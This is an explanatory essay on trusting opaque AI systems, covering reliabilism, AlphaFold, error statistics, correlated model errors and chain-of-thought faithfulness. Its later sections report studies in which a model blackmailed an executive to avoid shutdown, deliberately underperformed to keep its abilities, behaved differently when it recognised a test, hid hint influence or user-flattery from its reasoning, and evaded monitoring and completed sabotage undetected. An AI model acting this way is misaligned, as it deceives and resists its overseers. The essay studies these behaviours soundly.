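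Universities still write most AI papers, but companies own most of the systems and are probably publishing less of what they know. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data went into them. Industry's share of the most influential work also seems to be falling. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, Stanford HAI counted 19 from industry in 2022 and six in 2024, though the numbers are small and citations to the 2024 papers are still coming in.

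Academics who want to work out why a modern network gives the answers it does still have plenty to study. In 2025, letting anyone download and modify the trained weights was the second most common way to release a notable model, after paid online access. But the networks academics can study this way are seldom the ones that hospitals or banks have bought.

Someone who takes a job in industry may still work on theory. Companies will pay to understand a failure that costs them money. They have less reason to pay for an explanation that competitors could use once it was published, which is the usual economic case for funding basic science with taxes. These figures also describe only the people who build AI, while Zittrain's argument includes chemists, doctors and engineers who use it. The figures don't show whether those users still look for explanations.

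### Would a perfect oracle make theories unnecessary?

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argued that an oracle whose predictions were always right would replace experiments, but that scientists would need theories as much as ever. He imagined an extraterrestrial visitor giving humanity an oracle that could predict the result of any possible experiment but explain nothing. If engineers described a spaceship to it, the oracle might predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but they still wouldn't know how to prevent the explosion. To improve the design, they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work, and they would need a design before they could ask the oracle anything.

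He is right that predictions alone don't design anything, but he may underrate trial and error. Engineers with free, instant predictions could change one part at a time and keep whatever helped, much as drug companies test variants of a drug on mice. They could not try every design, because a ship with 20 parts and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible designs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take over 3,000 years. Changing single parts would often improve the design, but progress could stall when an improvement needed many changes at once, and this method would never produce a kind of part that wasn't on the list.

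Current AI systems can also propose designs, which Deutsch's oracle could not. This weakens his argument that people would need theories to know what to ask. It also increases reliance, because engineers then depend on the machine for both the question and the answer, rather than the answer alone.

Mario Krenn and co-authors opened a 2022 article on scientific understanding with a similar oracle, one that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They agreed that it would transform science and technology, but wrote that scientists would still not be satisfied because they would want to understand how it made its predictions. Deutsch argues that theories are useful, whereas Krenn and his co-authors describe what scientists want. A patient who only wants a cure could agree with them about scientists and still be content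 with the oracle.

They are still hopeful about AI. It can reveal things people couldn't otherwise observe, or serve as inspiration for new ideas. They also imagine systems that would understand something and then teach it to human scientists. Such a system would help reduce intellectual debt if it existed and people could tell that its lessons were true.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett are less confident that scientists would notice what they were missing. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, they warned of a phase of science in which researchers produce more but understand less. A scientist with an accurate model may believe she understands a phenomenon better than she does. She may also believe she is considering every promising hypothesis when she is considering only those her AI tools can test. Unlike Krenn's scientists, who know they lack an explanation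 and look for one, these scientists would not look because they think they already have it. Messeri and Crockett based their warning on research into how people and communities come to know things, and did not measure how often working scientists make these mistakes.

### Does AI narrow the range of research?

It is easier to measure how widely scientists use AI than how well they understand it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI, and human experts largely agreed with its classifications. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

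To compare the range of subjects the papers covered, the researchers represented each one as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the spread of batches of AI papers and batches of other papers from the same field. The typical spread of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

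Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that shared a non-AI source. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers build on one popular result without taking much notice of each other, and sometimes duplicate each other's work.

Individual scientists have strong career incentives to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. This may be partly because ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to take up new tools. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

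Scientists used AI more on some topics than others mainly because more data were available. This supports Zittrain's view that machine learning goes where the data are, but not his claim about funding, since Hao and colleagues found that funding priority was almost unrelated to where scientists used AI. They did not test whether funders in general had turned from theory towards answers. They fear that AI moves science away from foundational questions, such as how natural phenomena originate, because data on origins are scarce. They infer this from the pattern of topics and did not count theories.

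A difference of 4.63% is also modest, and it compares two kinds of paper from the same period, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, and the rest could be as varied as ever. Papers that use AI also share a vocabulary, so two abstracts that both mention neural networks may be measured as more similar than their subjects are.

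*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. The study covered over a million papers from the same database and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. This is a large advantage, since only about one paper in ten can rank that high, though part of it may reflect a fashion for citing AI papers.

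The kind of creativity depended on how scientists used the AI. Those who applied an existing model as a tool tended to combine old ideas in new ways and were less likely to introduce new terms, which the study uses as a sign of new concepts. Scientists who had modified a model to suit their own problem introduced new concepts more often. Ding and colleagues conclude that AI, used as a tool, mostly widens the search among things people already know. Their findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because papers that are each unusual may still be concentrated in the same data-rich areas.

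Recent evidence on funding comes from the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States. Grant proposals written with help from AI were more likely to win money and less distinctive compared with earlier research. However, a less distinctive proposal can still be based on theory, and the part of Zittrain's argument about public money remains the least tested.

### When the debt is worth taking on

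Zittrain does not want people to refuse unexplained answers. Only "the consummate pedant", he writes, would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. If doctors had waited to prescribe aspirin until its mechanism was explained in 1995, patients would have gone 98 years without it for no benefit. Where little is at stake, an explanation may never be needed, such as why an AI that invents pizza recipes pairs peanut butter with banana. For health predictions, he wants a record of where people are using answers they can't explain, so that researchers know which to work on first. To make this possible, he suggests that companies deposit data and algorithms with academics or in escrow.

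An unexplained prediction can also lead to a theory. Aspirin's effects gave pharmacologists something to explain, and AlphaFold 2's predicted protein shapes may do the same for biologists. If a model reliably predicts something that no existing theory does, theorists have probably missed a pattern in the world, and they can run the model on thousands of cases to narrow down what it might be.

They could also waste years on a coincidence. Zittrain mentions a well-known list of absurd correlations, including one between the divorce rate in Maine and the amount of margarine Americans eat. A computer that compares every pair among 1,000 unrelated statistics makes 499,500 comparisons. If one pair in 10,000 matches closely by chance, it will report about 50 connections. Testing each one on new data would remove most of them. Explaining the rest takes people who know the subject, and Zittrain expects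 universities to stop producing them. Intellectual debt therefore leads to theory only if somebody keeps paying theorists when the unexplained answers are already good enough to sell.

The philosopher David Weinberger goes further and suggests that some phenomena may have no simple theory. A computer might predict them from thousands of small influences that do not reduce to anything like Newton's law of gravity. If so, scientists will never be able to explain why those predictions work, and those who insist on an explanation will either wait for ever or accept one that is too simple to be true.

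Zittrain accepts that some natural phenomena may have no theory, but replies that people are about to build many more, in the form of systems that only other AI can predict. The people who run a market can choose whether to fill it with pricing models that react to each other, whereas nobody chose how complicated proteins would be. Weinberger's point is also hard to act on, because a phenomenon without a theory looks the same as one whose theory nobody has found yet. In 1950, aspirin would have looked like a good candidate for a phenomenon without a theory, because it had been used successfully for half a century and nobody had yet explained how it worked.

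## Is a record of correct answers enough reason to trust a system?

A long record of correct answers is a good reason to trust a system on similar questions. How much trust it supports depends on how many answers people checked, how they chose which ones to check, and whether anything has changed since. Doctors prescribed aspirin based on this kind of record before anyone could explain how it worked.

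### The case for yes

The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned this attitude into a theory of knowledge in 1979. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. A child who spots her father in a crowded station is justified in believing he is there, although she couldn't explain how she recognises faces.

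Goldman used an espresso machine to show why reliability is valuable. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, so it gives no reason to expect another. A track record matters because a long run of good cups is hard to explain by luck.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to follow. They argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results, provided the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman's theory doesn't require people to have any evidence that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

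- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Formanek consider the tests strong evidence and expert judgement alone rather weak. Each reason can depend on the reliability of another process. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by scattering households at random, so its results are worthless if the random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

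The argument may be most persuasive in medicine, because medical explanations are so often wrong. The philosopher Alex John London points out that surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London adds that doctors' judgement is often opaque, since it draws on associations they may be unable to put into words. If patients accept opaque judgement from doctors, it is odd to reject a more accurate program because it is opaque.

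He wants regulators to limit an AI system to the particular tasks it has been tested on, just as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. People who quote the argument can easily leave out this condition.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, staff are justified in believing its doses are right. However, Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another thinks it is safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program, but its record of correct answers doesn't show which choice is better.

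The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argues that opaque systems are worth using when a wrong answer does little harm relative to the value of a right one. An advertiser loses almost nothing by showing someone the wrong advertisement. In her own field, researchers have to outline the objects in microscope images by hand, which takes so long that doctoral students plan their projects to avoid it. A network can do the job, and a few wrong pixels don't matter, so L in the shopkeeper's formula is small. Holm also accepts opaque systems where mistakes are serious, if they give the best results available, but she warns that they can be biased or fail on unfamiliar cases.

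### A good record for a bad reason

Emily Sullivan argues that evidence connecting a model to the world is what matters, which explains why two systems with equally good records can deserve different amounts of trust. She compares two opaque networks, one that identifies skin cancer from photographs and one that supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from their faces. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network has probably learned a real relationship. No comparable evidence links faces to sexual orientation, and the second network may have learned how people groom themselves or hold the camera.

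*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses a more extreme case. In 2016 two researchers trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. The network did not represent any theory of why people commit crimes. Critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly. If that was true of the whole collection, a network that detected smiles would have scored well on both the training and test photographs, since both came from that collection. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would have added correct answers without revealing that it was detecting smiles.

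Durán concludes that accuracy alone was the wrong sort of evidence to rely on here. A strict reliabilist could reply that the network was unreliable, because it would have failed on photographs taken another way. That seems right, but it means that people had a record of a different process from the one they cared about.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example of an opaque system that has earned people's trust. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years.

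Every two years since 1994, researchers have held the CASP contest to test methods of predicting protein shapes. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published, so nobody can look up the answers or train a model on them. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how much of each predicted protein lies close to its true position. Scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result.

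AlphaFold also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid in a protein. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and a score below 50 means that biologists shouldn't treat that part of the prediction as a shape. The scores make the record more useful because researchers can check the accuracy of confident and doubtful predictions separately. A biologist can then trust the prediction for one end of a protein but not the other.

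The contest covered only about a hundred proteins and parts of proteins, while AlphaFold's developers had published over 200 million predictions by 2022. Later studies found weaknesses that the contest had not revealed. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with the raw experimental data for 102 crystal structures. They found that even the parts predicted with very high confidence had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. Roughly a tenth of these parts had errors too large for detailed work such as designing a drug.

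Some proteins switch between two shapes. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold on seven such proteins that were not in its training data. It found both shapes for only one, even with about 280,000 predictions. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to be lower for predictions that matched the experiments than for other predictions.

A newer version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts where a small molecule such as a drug attaches to a protein. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the attachment site on a computer so that the molecule should no longer fit. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed it there. This suggests that their predictions rely partly on where such molecules usually attach, rather than on whether the molecule fits. Tests on natural proteins would rarely reveal this, because the usual place is normally the right one.

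It is still reasonable to trust AlphaFold on the single stable shape of an ordinary protein. Biologists know about these weaknesses because laboratories keep producing new experimental results to compare with its predictions. The imaginary hospital's discharge program faced no comparable test after its first year.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose someone checks 300 randomly chosen answers from a system and finds no mistakes. The system's error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes mistakes will often answer 300 questions correctly.

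If the true error rate is p, each answer has a chance of 1 − p of being right, and the chance that n random answers are all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high error rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

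p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in 300 checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A system that answers a million questions a day could therefore have this perfect record and still make 10,000 mistakes a day.

The same formula gives the chance of discovering a rare fault. If a fault affects one question in 10,000, the chance that it never appears in 300 random checks is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, so the checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. A system that answers a million questions a day would give about 100 faulty answers daily.

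| Random checks, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Possible errors per million answers | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

The 95% means that a system with an error rate above 1% would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the error rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what people knew beforehand, including any independent reason to expect the system to work, which is the kind of evidence Sullivan asks for.

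The upper limit on the error rate is also too low if the checkers miss errors. If they catch only half of the wrong answers, a clean record of 300 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. In general, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), where n is the number of answers checked and d is the chance that a check catches an error.

A record of correct answers is enough for many purposes, such as sorting invoices, where an error rate of 1% is fine. If checking one answer about export licences takes an afternoon, one person would need over a century to check 30,000 of them.

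The derivation assumes that the checked answers are a random sample of the answers people will later rely on. In practice, people often test a system before they rely on it, and a sample of any size may then be misleading.

### When the questions change

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory that raises their risk, so when a scan is unclear, the program is right to rate the cancer as more likely to be serious for anyone with that postcode. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still rates these patients the same way. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and because the patients recover, the operations seem to have saved them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised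 trial would reveal the overtreatment. They also point out that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change over time as they take in new data.

The questions can also change when a system is used in a new place or situation. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. Durán gives the example of face recognition during the Covid pandemic, when a program with an excellent record on uncovered faces might misidentify people wearing masks.

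Old software can fail in this way too. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4. The software stored a number related to the rocket's sideways speed in a space that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, but it did on Ariane 5, which was faster. Every successful Ariane 4 flight had added to the software's record without testing it at Ariane 5's higher speed.

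Using a system's answers can change the question it needs to answer. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as safer than average. It was right, because hospitals were sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it would have sent asthmatics home and more of them would have died. In London's view, the network correctly predicted who was likely to die given the usual care, but it had no record of predicting who could do without that care.

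Even a small change in the inputs can make a system less accurate. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test for image-recognition systems by following, as closely as they could, the procedure behind ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The systems' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Newer systems may lose less, but users of the older ones had no reason to expect any drop.

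### When the errors fall on the cases that matter

An average error rate gives every question equal weight. Suppose 10,000 people go to hospital with chest pain, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. A program that tells everyone to go home is right 99% of the time, but it misses all 100 heart attacks.

A random check of 300 of these patients would include about three heart attacks. The examiner would probably notice if the program had missed all three. But if it missed only one heart attack in ten, she would most likely find nothing wrong. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks, the program must catch every heart attack in a sample of 300 people who had one, and she would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen patients to find that many. She could check far fewer patients by looking for heart attack cases deliberately and reporting their results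 separately.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a real case of this kind in 2020, in a network that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87, meaning that given two random X-rays, one with a collapsed lung and one without, it would rate the one with the collapsed lung as more suspicious 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But most of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the tube doctors put in to treat the condition. The network scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one, the untreated patients with whom a hospital would most need help.

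The philosopher Paul Humphreys, himself a reliabilist about computers, argued that a single mistake can be so bad that people should stop regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that, after a flawless history, places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

Durán accepts that this is a serious problem for reliabilism. He replies in part that users can run the system again under similar conditions. If the same terrible error recurs, it is very unlikely to be a random glitch, and something is wrong with the system. If it doesn't, users may have been unlucky and can keep their trust. This test works for a computer that occasionally miscalculates. It helps less with a neural network that gives the same answer every time, because nearly all of its errors will recur. If a chatbot varies its answers, an error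 that affects one user in twenty may not recur on the second attempt.

His other suggestion is to call a system reliable only under stated conditions, such as faces without masks, and to suspend that judgement when the conditions no longer hold. This is close to London's rule for medicine and seems the better reply, although someone has to foresee the problem with masks before a pandemic. Humphreys also seems to go too far if he means that one disaster is always enough reason to distrust a system. A program that misses one cancer in a thousand may make a terrible mistake every week and still be much safer than the doctors it replaces. A disaster does justify a search for similar cases.

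### When a system can recognise a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced the pollutants in the exhaust during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate, but regulators could not use them to judge how much the cars polluted on the road.

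Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to tell the two apart. On the scale used for the X-ray network, where guessing scores 0.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

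Experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025 suggest that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers gave the company's model Claude Opus 4 a fictional job handling a firm's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

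The researchers did not randomly assign the model's conclusion, so the conclusion may not have caused the whole difference. The scenario was also far-fetched, and it tested the model's actions rather than the accuracy of its answers. An earlier experiment is closer to the case of an oracle. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. The model got 99% right when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% when it had read a document indicating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Apollo created this incentive deliberately, and nobody has shown that deployed chatbots often give worse answers for such reasons. But the results show that a model's score can depend on what it has read about how the score will be used.

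If a system answers differently when it is being tested, 30,000 test answers are no better than 300 as evidence of how it answers in ordinary use. It is safer to choose which answers to check after the system has given them to real users, because the sample then comes from ordinary use. A shopkeeper does the same when she spot-checks her invoices. This method works only where somebody can still establish the right answer afterwards, and a bank that has refused a loan usually can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

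### Asking several oracles

A user who can't check an answer could put the same question to another system. Nick Bostrom suggested this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Developers would build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple mechanism would show people an answer only if all of them agreed. He was thinking of an oracle that might try to manipulate its users, and he expected the method to reduce the danger only slightly.

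It can work extremely well against ordinary mistakes. Take two oracles that each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of questions. They agree on 90.5% of all questions, and only about one in 360 of the answers they agree on is wrong. But if both make exactly the same mistakes, they are wrong together 5% of the time. They then never disagree, and the second oracle adds nothing.

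Ariane 5 carried a second guidance unit in case the first one failed. It ran the same software and failed for the same reason. Writing the software twice helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran them all on a million test cases. Because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

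Language models have much more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text and often by similar methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

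For yes-or-no questions, the calculation needs the rate at which both oracles are wrong at once. The 60% can't be used, because two wrong oracles always give the same answer to such questions. The studies make it a poor assumption that oracles err independently, and they suggest that the assumption is getting worse as models improve, though both studies used models that have since been surpassed.

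Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg in holding that agreement between simulations is good evidence only if the models differ substantially in structure, not just in a few settings. When they do, a shared result is unlikely to come from a shared mistake. By that standard, Bostrom's "slightly different" oracles are too similar. A chatbot and a program that calculates the answer from a physical theory would make a better pair than two chatbots.

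People can also estimate how many errors two oracles share by counting how often they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each is wrong 5% of the time and they disagree on 4% of questions, each must be wrong alone on 2%, so both are wrong on the other 3%:

share wrong together = 5% − (4% ÷ 2) = 3%

Suppose two systems each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong and agree on 96% of them. Accepting only the answers they agree on reduces the error rate from 5% to about 3.1%, whereas it would fall to 0.28% if their errors were independent. We can measure how often they agree without knowing the correct answers, but someone has to check answers to find the 5% error rate.

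## Can explanations or inspection of the model replace checking its answers?

Explanations and inspection can reveal faults that a record of correct answers doesn't show, but they can't replace checking the answers. They usually show only part of how a system works, and even a complete account wouldn't show that a particular answer is true. They matter most when nobody can check the answer, as with the plumber's refused loan.

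### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The plumber couldn't use an explanation that listed all of the loan network's hundred facts and their weights, but one that gave only the top two would be incomplete. Yampolskiy concludes that an explanation can become more accurate only by becoming harder to understand.

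This treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose the bank tells her that the network would have approved the loan if her income had been £4,000 higher and everything else the same. That explanation covers only one fact in a hundred, but it can be entirely true and she can understand it. The bank can confirm it by changing the income figure and running the network again.

Yampolskiy then compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a computer file in such a way that the original can be restored exactly. A useful explanation, he reasons, must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every file, however. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits (zeros and ones), and the number of shorter files is only

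1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

At least one file of n bits therefore cannot be compressed into a shorter one. Nearly all of them resist compression, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. By analogy, some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model itself.

The mathematics is right, but it shows only that some decisions resist compression, not that the plumber's refusal is one of them. Nearly all files picked at random resist compression, but trained networks are not random. Engineers often round off a network's weights, or remove many of them, with little loss of accuracy. Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A zipped letter is shorter than the original, but nobody can read it. In his own survey of the literature, Yampolskiy quotes researchers who make this distinction.

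He considers limiting an AI to decisions it can explain, but rejects the idea because those wouldn't always be the best decisions, and worse decisions may be less safe. That drawback has to be weighed against the benefit of explanations. A bank, for example, might accept a few more bad loans in exchange for rules its staff can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data is a table of meaningful facts, like the plumber's. If she is right, requiring a readable model may make decisions based on such data only slightly worse.

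Yampolskiy also argues from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy pairs each AI decision with a statement about numbers, and each explanation with a proof. Since some true statements have no proof, he infers that some decisions have no explanation.

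This is the weakest step, because he concedes that the pairing need not preserve what the decision was about. A librarian could number her books, and the ones with prime numbers would still divide into chapters. Anyone can also work through the loan network's 60,000 multiplications and prove that it refused the plumber. Gödel's theorem could matter to someone who asks an oracle an unsettled question in pure mathematics, but it has no bearing on whether a plumber repays her debts.

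Yampolskiy is more convincing about the limits of human understanding. He imagines a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The explanation is short and, if true, proves that the move was right. But if the opponent has three possible replies each time, the game can go in 3¹¹ = 177,147 ways. No player could follow them all, though a second computer could check every one. When a decision doesn't come with a proof, a very capable system might have reasons that nobody could follow, even with a lifetime to study them.

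An incomplete explanation may still be enough to expose a particular fault. One example is the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as safer than average. Researchers had used the same records to train another model, which produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowered the risk of death, which doctors could see would be a dangerous guide to treatment. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and they didn't have to understand the rest of it to decide against using it on patients.

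They also couldn't rule out that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that didn't appear in the readable model. Finding a fault through a partial explanation doesn't show that the system has no others.

### Asking a chatbot why

A chatbot will explain almost any answer on request. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe. When a user asks for reasons, the model runs again and produces new text that suits the request. Nothing requires this second run to draw on how the model produced the original answer. The result reads like an explanation because the model has learned from many explanations written by people.

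In 2023, lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar recounts that one of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. He thought he was checking the answer, but he was relying on the same system that had produced it. Sarkar also cites psychological research in which extra information made a request more persuasive even when it was irrelevant. An invented reason can therefore be worse than none, because it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

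### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model processes the steps as it writes them and they can affect the answer. People or other programs can monitor the steps for signs of trouble, but the model may leave out something that affected its answer.

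*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the answer in a written hint 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. In the other 30% or so, someone who read the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

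| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

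The models were most likely to mention hints that suggested cheating and least likely to mention social pressure. This is a problem for people who ask chatbots for advice, because they are more likely to apply social pressure by mentioning their own opinions than to supply stolen answers.

The rates depend a good deal on the method. When Young classified the same cases another way, the overall figure rose to 82.6%. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues had found rates of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1, for which Young found 74.8%, and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the final answers would have learned much less.

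*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from tests on small models that reasoning that omits the hint isn't necessarily false. A professor's opinion might lead a model to look again at option C and find an argument for it. The written reasoning could then describe that argument correctly without mentioning what prompted it. A model can also mention a hint while comparing answers at the end, even if the hint had no influence. Tests like Young's therefore measure disclosure better than they measure whether the reasoning is genuine. But a user who wants to know whether the chatbot is flattering her needs that disclosure.

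Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, studied flattery more directly. They asked 15 models about contested subjects, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's leanings either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. When an answer took the user's side, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor it to the user. Such decisions appeared less often in every model's reasoning when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

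Part of this gap may be coincidence. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's in only 43% to 58% of cases, roughly what we would expect if the user's leanings had no effect. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions on which a model took a firm side without any information about the user. But if tool results influence models less, more of those matches would be accidental, and there would be no decision to record.

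Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and judge how far each answer had been tailored to the user. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the information came through a tool. Telling the models to name their sources and describe how each one shaped the answer didn't reliably help either.

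Reasoning may also become harder to monitor as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

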